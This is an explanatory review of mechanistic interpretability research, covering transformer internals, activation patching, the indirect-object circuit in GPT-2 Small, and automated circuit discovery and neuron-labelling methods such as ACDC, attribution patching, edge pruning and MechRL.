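# Automation, scaling and shared benchmarks in mechanistic interpretability research

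## What is mechanistic interpretability, and why were automation, scale and benchmarks expected to come next?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. People write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody specifies what those numbers should compute. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Other ways of explaining a model relate its outputs to its inputs, for example by ranking the words of a prompt by their influence. In a mechanistic study, the researcher changes something inside the network, runs it again and checks whether the output changes.

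Since 2024, several groups of researchers have surveyed the field and set out what it should do next, and they largely agree. They want software to do work that people now do by hand, methods that work on the largest models, and shared benchmarks for telling right explanations from wrong ones. The reasons are easiest to see in a well-known example, a circuit that five researchers traced in the language model GPT-2 Small in 2022.

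### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. A layer does not replace the stream but adds to it:

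stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at the top is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the components have added to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additive view as central to the field because it lets researchers split the computation into contributions from separate parts. A final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

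The attention part of a layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight, or attention, that key's position gets. The head then adds up the "value" vectors from these positions, multiplied by their weights, and writes the result into the stream. Researchers can therefore study which positions a head attends to separately from what it copies from them.

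The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. Each number this function outputs is the activation of one neuron.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of cats and for images of cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, usually as directions in the space of activations rather than as single neurons.

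The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features stored along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other a little, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few of them are active at once.

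Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model of the effect. The network compresses a vector of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then approximates the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and only two hidden dimensions, the trained network stores more of the features when each one occurs more rarely.

If real models do this, a researcher needs a way to pull the overlapping features apart, and the most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. For an activation vector x, a common version computes f = ReLU(Ax + a), where f is much longer than x, and then a reconstruction x̂ = Df + d. Training minimises

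‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of f to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with a few entries from a large dictionary. The columns of D are the candidate feature directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists many faults in the method, including that the reconstructions lose information and that sparseness is only a stand-in for being understandable. Such a tool may not even be needed, since Barez and colleagues cite recent findings that the wide MLP layers of transformers are fairly interpretable as they are.

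### Ablation and activation patching

Finding a direction or a head that correlates with some property of the input does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the model. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input.

Activation patching is the more delicate version. Bereska and Gavves illustrate the usual protocol with two prompts, one about the Colosseum, which the model should place in Rome, and one about the Eiffel Tower, which it should place in Paris. The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and stores its internal activations, then runs it on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The researcher then repeats the Eiffel Tower run with a single activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation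 carried the information about the place.

Pasting a "clean" activation into the altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, testing them for necessity one at a time will miss both.

### A circuit found by hand

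*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these methods to explain one narrow skill of GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. The researchers generated sentences of this form from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

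A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. To find out whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one route through the network. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sends along a chosen route with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered.

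The researchers first measured each head's direct effect on the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Three of them raised the logit difference, and these attended mostly to "Mary". They guessed that these three heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads Name Mover Heads.

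The researchers next asked why these heads attend to Mary and not to John. By patching the paths into the heads' queries, they found four earlier heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and keep the Name Mover Heads from attending to that name. To find out what information the four heads pass on, the researchers built further sets of sentences in which the repeated name's identity and position gave conflicting signals. Both signals had an effect, but position had the larger one. The four heads do not attend directly to the first "John", so the information about its position had to come from somewhere else. With more patching, the researchers traced it back to heads that detect the repetition.

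The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | Where it attends | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | from the token after the first "John" back to that "John" | passes information about the name one position along |
| Duplicate Token | from the second "John" to the first | signals that the name has already occurred, and where |
| Induction | from the second "John" to the token after the first | gives the same signal by another route |
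| S-Inhibition | from the last token to the second "John" | turns the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | from the last token to the names, mostly "Mary" | copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative Name Mover | from the last token to the names | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | from the last token, with varied patterns | takes over if someone removes the Name Mover Heads |

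The last class was unexpected. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not establish the cause. Ablating a component can therefore change the mechanism under study.

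Patching is routine once someone has decided what to patch, but people had to pick the task, write the templates, choose the comparison sentences, decide which route to follow at each stage, look at attention patterns, guess what a head was for and invent an experiment to test the guess. Sharkey and colleagues describe this process as the least formulaic step in circuit research. They say it relies on the researcher's intuition and rarely appears in published papers, which report only the final explanation. Five people did this work for one kind of sentence and still left gaps. They skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They also did not intervene on the MLPs in their main experiments, although the model fails at the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out together.

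### How good was the explanation?

Wang and colleagues had no established test, so they proposed three criteria. The first was faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. They ablated everything outside the circuit by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Setting outputs to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

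They gave a simple example of how faithfulness can mislead. If a model contains two identical sub-circuits and either one is enough, a circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the explanation. So they added completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same set of heads is knocked out of both. They also added minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to make a difference under some set of knockouts. The circuit passed the minimality test, though for some heads the difference was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

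The circuit did not pass the completeness test. Randomly chosen knockouts revealed no problem, but a search for damaging sets of heads found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

They also tested a smaller circuit that lacked the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would seem the better explanation, and only the knockout tests showed that it was worse.

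Wang and colleagues also tested their account by altering the prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. This is decent evidence that the account is at least partly right, though they conceded that a person could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

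Researchers have used this example ever since. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model as its test case. In a transcript in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the main classes of head when asked.

### From one circuit to a research programme

Automation is the most direct way to reduce the manual labour. Bereska and Gavves wrote that tracing a model's computations by hand quickly becomes infeasible as models grow, and they treated automation as part of scaling. Rai and colleagues called for automated analysis of features and circuits, partly to save effort and partly because human interpretation is subjective and hard to reproduce. They also wanted software to propose hypotheses, possibly under human oversight.

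By 2025, Sharkey and colleagues could cite language models that describe neurons and features, and programs that identify the components relevant to a task. Programs of the second kind would replace the rounds of path patching, but they need a person to define the task first and would not have worked out that a Name Mover Head copies names. Sharkey and colleagues also warned that even fully automating the existing methods would not produce satisfactory explanations, because the methods themselves are not good enough.

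Wang and colleagues raised the question of scale themselves, since GPT-2 Small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. When they took a first look at the larger GPT-2 Medium, they again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but some of these did not attend to either name. Other circuits also come from fairly small models. In the list that Rai and colleagues compiled, a circuit for comparing years comes from GPT-2 Small, and one for completing code documentation comes from a four-layer toy model. The largest model in the list is Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, in which researchers studied simple arithmetic. Rai and colleagues also mention a study of multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, as a demonstration that circuit methods can be applied to a model that large.

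The focus on small models would be less of a problem if their circuits also appeared in large ones. Rai and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Some kinds of attention head recur across many models, but two small networks that learn the same arithmetic from different random starting weights can end up with different algorithms. If circuits do not carry over, researchers have to start again with each model.

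These surveys also use "scale" to mean more than size. Bereska and Gavves include task complexity, the share of a model's behaviour that an analysis covers, and the time the analysis takes. Barez and colleagues add that most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas worrying behaviours such as deception can unfold over long stretches of generated text.

The case for benchmarks follows from the difficulty Wang and colleagues had in evaluating their own circuit. Nobody knew the correct circuit in GPT-2 Small, so they could test their account only against criteria they had written themselves. Rai and colleagues found this problem throughout the field, where ad hoc evaluations prevented consistent comparison. Bereska and Gavves feared that researchers would pick their most convincing examples and mistake hypotheses for conclusions. The remedy in all of these surveys is a ground-truth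 model, a network whose correct circuit is known in advance. Tracr, for example, compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check a circuit-finding method's results against the known circuit. Rai and colleagues doubted that success on such artificial networks would transfer to ones that learned from data.

Shared benchmarks seem to have progressed less than automation or scale. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say that some automation is necessary and already in use, though human judgement is still essential. They also report that the field lacks widely accepted evaluation standards, and they call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks its most pressing open problems. Part of the difficulty is that researchers score sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and sparseness, but circuit methods on faithfulness or speed. Some critics think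 the field is pursuing the wrong goals altogether.

### Why the three depend on each other

Interpretability at scale needs automation because there are too many cases to check by hand. The completeness test covers every subset of the circuit. Its 26 heads alone have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, even ignoring the token positions at which they act, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. With sparse autoencoders, the components can number in the millions, too many for any team to inspect one by one.

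The software that makes such numbers manageable often takes shortcuts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without carrying it out. They consider it unclear whether this first-order approximation is good enough, so researchers need to check it against a trustworthy standard.

Automation also needs that standard because a program keeps or discards components according to a score, so it will miss whatever the score leaves out. A person studying a circuit can notice that something is off, as Wang and colleagues did when the output barely changed after they removed the Name Mover Heads. A program that removed heads from GPT-2 Small as long as the logit difference held steady could well stop at something like the cut-down circuit, with a gap of 0.1 and no backup heads. Bereska and Gavves connect this problem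 to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Barez and colleagues worry that if researchers use automated interpretability to improve the models that later do the interpreting, the scores could rise without any gain in understanding.

Benchmarks are hard to extend to large models. Researchers can know the correct circuit in advance when they have built the network themselves, but they can only build small, simple networks this way. They have no known correct circuit to check against in a frontier model, and Barez and colleagues leave open whether a mechanistic explanation has one objectively correct answer.

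## Can software find a circuit without a human?

Software can now do most of the patching that took Wang and colleagues so long, but only after a person has set up the problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it and choose a metric for it. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or single neurons. Third, they patch one part after another to find which ones the behaviour needs. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), and most later methods automate the same step.

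### Testing one connection at a time

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the final logits. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is part of the second's input. Since all components share the residual stream, nearly every node has an edge to every later one. A head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, so an edge can affect where a head attends without affecting what it copies.

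GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges of this kind, by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The number follows from the architecture. If the layers are numbered from 0, the heads in layer l read from 1 + 13l earlier nodes: the input, plus 12 heads and an MLP for each earlier layer. These numbers add up to 870 over the 12 layers, and each layer's heads have 36 inputs between them. The MLPs also read the heads in their own layer, which gives them 1,014 edges in total, and the logits read all 157 nodes before them:

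36 × 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

These edges have 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets, too many to test, so ACDC sweeps once from the output back to the input. It uses pairs of prompts, each with a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one, similar in form, that does not. It then works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all activations.
2. Start with a circuit H that contains every edge of the full model G.
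3. Go to the node nearest the output. For each edge into it, replace what the edge carries with the stored corrupted value and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. Drop the edge for good if D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ. Otherwise put it back.
5. Move to the next node towards the input and repeat.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the circuit and the full model make identical predictions. An edge stays in the circuit only if cutting it increases D by at least τ, a threshold the researcher sets.

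Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found by hand. One lets GPT-2 Small continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this circuit, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five types of component that the earlier researchers had described.

ACDC took eight minutes on one graphics processor to find nine heads that were enough to do indirect object identification, the task from Wang and colleagues' study. The run used 50 sentences from a single template and treated each head as one node. All nine heads are among the 26 in the circuit found by hand, but ACDC missed the rest, including the Negative Name Mover Heads. When Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by the logit difference, no threshold recovered these heads, because removing them improves the score. Scoring by KL divergence did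 recover them, but only at a threshold about 14 times lower, which also included many heads outside the hand-found circuit.

ACDC can also miss redundant components. Take the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which equals 1 if either x or y is 1. If both are 1 and ACDC tests x first, removing x doesn't change the output, so ACDC drops it permanently. The output then depends on y, so ACDC keeps y. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer. The Name Mover Heads and their backups in GPT-2 Small may be a naturally occurring example.

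ACDC's results sometimes differed from the hand-found circuits without being wrong. In a small model that completes Python documentation, ACDC recovered five of eight heads. Two of the three it left out did not matter for the prompts used, and it added one that the original researchers had also added later to improve their circuit.

ACDC has also helped another group study a new question, how GPT-2 Small picks the pronoun after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". In the resulting circuit, information about the name passes through the position of the word "is", which surprised the researchers. They then checked that, when nothing is ablated, the heads involved attend as the circuit implies.

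### Estimating every effect from a gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects from a gradient instead. If e is the clean value of an activation, e′ its corrupted value and L the metric, then

L(with e′ in place of e) − L(clean) ≈ (e′ − e)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the actual change in the activation gives a straight-line estimate of the effect. The method takes little compute because one backward pass, the calculation developers use to train networks, gives the gradients for all activations. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the values of e and e′.

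*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to edges, ranked them by the absolute value of their scores and kept the top ones, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). On two of three tasks, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, though its scores were not very good estimates of the effects of real patching. In the documentation model, a straight-line fit between scores and effects had an R² of just 0.27, and EAP tended to overestimate the effects. It seems that a rough ranking is often enough to separate the important edges from the thousands that do nothing. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it kept gave even better results.

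The straight-line estimate fails where the function is flat. Attention weights are a common case. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the match between query and key. Suppose the match is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight then drops from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But at 8 the curve is almost level, with a slope of 0.0003, so the formula predicts a change of −10 × 0.0003, or about −0.003, which makes an edge that determines where the head attends look irrelevant.

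Hanna and colleagues fixed much of this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean value:

score = (e′ − e)ᵀ · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken k/m of the way from corrupted to clean, for k = 1 to m

With m = 5, the example uses the slopes at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 0.075, so the estimate is −0.75, fairly close to the true −0.88. In a real model, Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two prompts and run the model on each blend, which gives the gradients for every edge at once. They call the method EAP-IG and found that five steps were enough.

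The blends also let EAP-IG use KL divergence as its metric, which EAP cannot do because the gradient of KL divergence is zero on the clean prompt. The circuit and the model agree on that prompt, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They scaled faithfulness so that a circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. Integrated gradients helped most on tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, where EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, and little else works without that edge. But integrated gradients did not help on indirect object identification. With the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits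 based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found another way for attribution patching to miss an important component. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and if the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look close to zero. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the estimates. For flat attention curves, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. On Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, the two changes together left far fewer important components near the bottom of the ranking, and most of the gain came from the attention fix. They still treat the scores as a filter and recommend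 real patching for the highest-scoring components.

### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC and the gradient methods judge edges one at a time, although an edge's importance can depend on which others are present. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced, adjusts all edges together. It gives each edge from node j to node i a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes the input to node i as

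Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ · (current output of j) + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · (corrupted output of j) ]

A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact, 0 replaces its signal with the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Training changes only the masks and keeps the model's weights fixed. The loss penalises both the KL divergence from the full model and the number of edges still in use. At the end, a cutoff rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

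Edge pruning recovered the correct circuits exactly in two small transformers compiled with Tracr, as ACDC had done when it replaced activations with zeros. On indirect object identification with many sentence templates, edge pruning needed less than half as many edges as ACDC for an equally faithful circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) describes a related method that adds controlled amounts of noise to the model's components and learns which ones can tolerate it.

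### Counting the runs

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one separately takes that many forward passes for a single pair of prompts. ACDC has the same upper limit but needs fewer passes in practice, presumably because it doesn't have to test a component's incoming edges once all its outgoing edges have been removed. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran ACDC on ten behaviours and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes for each.

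The times and KL divergences below come from Bhaskar and colleagues, who ran three of the methods on 200 indirect-object sentences and had each remove about 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | Runs of the model per pair of prompts | Time for 200 sentences | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | up to 32,491 forward | 5 h 13 min | 0.92 |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 21 s | 3.47 |
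| EAP-IG, five steps | about 6 forward, 5 backward | not tested | not tested |
| Edge pruning | 1 forward and 1 backward per training step, plus corrupted runs | 46 min | 0.25 |

A circuit that guessed at random between the two names would have a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than chance. Speed also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 sentences, EAP took almost three and a half hours, while edge pruning, which used the same number of training steps as before, took 51 minutes.

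The gap between ACDC and EAP grows with the size of the model. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has 3.87 million edges, so ACDC could need that many runs of a network about 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small, while EAP would still need three passes per pair. The numbers are larger still for finer parts such as neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

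Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 high-end graphics processors. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With only an instruction in the prompt, the full model was right 82% of the time, and a circuit with 1,041 edges, or 0.03% of the total, was right 79% of the time. They found another circuit for prompts with worked examples, and it shared 653 edges with the first, which suggests that the model solves the task in much the same way in both settings.

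### Circuits made of features

A list of heads and MLPs may be hard to interpret because each of them can do several unrelated jobs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the features of sparse autoencoders as the nodes instead. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They then rewrote each activation vector x as

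x = (sum of active features, each times its direction) + constant + error

The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues keep it as a separate node so the rewritten model computes exactly what the original did. They use integrated gradients to estimate the effect of every feature and error node, drop the nodes whose effect is below a threshold, and do the same for the edges between the remaining nodes.

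For subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 "neurons" to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance collapsed. Their "neurons" are also single coordinates of the layer outputs and the residual stream, not hidden units inside an MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) addresses the separate question of how compact a circuit of MLP neurons would be.

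One of these circuits shows how the model picks the verb after a phrase like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause between the subject and the verb, and a last group promotes the matching verb form. This is much closer to an explanation than a list of heads would be. But to leave few enough nodes for people to label, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 remained, and that circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

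They also used feature circuits to improve a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses, which had been trained on data in which gender and profession coincided perfectly. A person looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those they judged unrelated to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88.5%. The person did not need to know beforehand that gender was the problem, but did have to recognise it in the features.

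### One policy for many behaviours

All these methods begin from nothing for each new behaviour. Khadka's system, MechRL, is an attempt to learn the search itself. Khadka used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, to train a single policy to cut edges from GPT-2 Small. At each step the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

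w · (1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left out of K, f is the faithfulness of what remains and τ is the target. The policy gains by cutting edges and loses heavily if faithfulness falls below the target.

The twelve training behaviours were four variants each of indirect object identification, the greater-than task and documentation completion. The policy found a circuit for each. Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven behaviours it had not seen in training, such as choosing a pronoun, completing an acronym and solving a simple syllogism. Its circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.997 on the pronouns and 0.83 on the syllogism. A short round of extra training on the syllogism shrank that circuit from 1,175 edges to 290 and raised its faithfulness to 0.92. Policies trained from scratch on the new behaviours, for more than twice as long, produced circuits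 1.3 to 3.3 times larger, so the original policy had evidently learned something general about pruning.

The policy is not yet a better way to find an individual circuit. The figures below compare the circuit it returned with the smallest circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG that reached a faithfulness of 0.9.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 edges, 11,918 passes | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 passes |
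| Greater-than | 84 edges, 4,383 passes | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 passes |
| Pronoun (new) | 67 edges, 4,155 passes | 100 edges | 390 edges, 2,422 passes |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 edges, 7,682 passes | target not reached | 290 edges, 2,446 passes |
| Country to capital (new) | target not reached | 3,000 edges | 650 edges at 0.89, 2,364 passes |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. The policy used fewer passes, but that count excludes the roughly 600,000 passes used to train it originally and about 40,000 more to train it further on each new behaviour. Khadka does not claim an overall saving.

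The policy also considers only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks as most promising, and prunes from those. This limit rules out some behaviours. Khadka left out induction, the well-studied ability to continue a repeated sequence, because it would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges. Still, the policy's choices differ from EAP-IG's ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would be absent from a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone, and deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

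### What people still supply

These programs locate components, but for a new behaviour even the frozen MechRL policy needs prompts, corrupted versions of those prompts, a success measure for the filter and a faithfulness target. Researchers have started to automate some of these choices, with mixed results.

Choosing which behaviour to study is the step that software can most clearly do without a human. Marks and colleagues used an existing clustering method to sort a model's predictions into thousands of groups and treated each group as a behaviour, so no one had to think of the behaviours in advance. They then computed a feature circuit for each one.

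When people do choose the behaviour, they usually assume that the model handles all examples of it in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They first ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B with an equal mixture of two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. Yet the circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. The software had merged two mechanisms into one circuit, which the faithfulness score did not show.

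The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote variants of four standard tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or the position of the box in question. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score of the circuit for recalling the first object in a list dropped from 0.93 to 0.27 when they tested it on the eighth. A researcher who wrote prompts about the first object would therefore have published a different circuit from one who wrote prompts about the eighth. To address this, Rai, Geva and Yao have software group the examples by their attribution scores before it looks for circuits, but they regard the groups only as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ.

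Matched pairs of prompts take the most work to prepare. The corrupted prompt in each pair has to change the answer while keeping nearly everything else the same. This is easy when the task is to swap names in a template, but much harder with ordinary data. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue that this difficulty has kept circuit research on the same few tasks. Their library, CircuitKIT, takes a user's own data, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and builds the corrupted prompts from a template that the user specifies. If no sensible corrupted version exists, it offers two methods that need only clean prompts, including IBCircuit.

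CircuitKIT also connects stages that used to require separate programs. It includes 13 discovery algorithms, though its developers have tested only six of them across several families of models. All the algorithms save their results in the same format. The library can then run six kinds of check on a circuit and use the circuit to change the model, for example by pruning or fine-tuning selected parts. This makes it easy to try several algorithms on one problem, but the user still has to decide which result to believe.

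ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the edges of hand-found circuits from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On indirect object identification, it scored 0.87 with KL divergence as the metric and 0.59 with the logit difference. Replacing activations with zeros instead of corrupted values gave perfect scores on both Tracr models, but lowered the KL score on indirect object identification from 0.87 to 0.54. Researchers can tell which settings worked when they have a hand-found circuit for comparison, but for a new behaviour they have only measures such as faithfulness, whose reliability is disputed.

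Software that finds a circuit does not explain what the circuit does. Conmy and colleagues left the interpretation to people, and Khadka's policy does not attempt it either. Larger circuits are harder to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues reduced CodeLlama-13B from 3.87 million edges to 1,041, then examined only a small region by hand and left the rest for future work. Interpretation is easier when features have readable labels, and interpretability agents now attempt it too.

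Researchers who study these algorithms divide the labour in a similar way. For *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a study of how to find circuits when components interact, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to debug code and run the experiments. The researchers approved every run and did the rest themselves: they had the idea, developed the theory, designed the experiments and interpreted the results.

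## Can a language model label what neurons and features do?

Language models can now write a short label for every neuron or feature in a model at low cost. The labels usually give a fair idea of the text that a feature responds to most strongly. They are less reliable about its weaker responses and its effect on the model's output.

### Explain, simulate, compare

The standard method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The method has three steps for each neuron.

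1. Explain: find the excerpts of text on which the neuron's activation is highest and show them to GPT-4, which writes a label.
2. Simulate: give GPT-4 only the label and some other excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Compare: compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

Suppose a neuron responds to "We meet on Monday or Friday" as in the first row below, and GPT-4 has proposed two labels for it. All the numbers are invented.

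| | We | meet | on | Monday | or | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Predicted from "words about appointments" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Each row has an average of 3, so with a for the real activations and s for the simulated ones, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − 3)(s − 3) / √[Σ(a − 3)² · Σ(s − 3)²]

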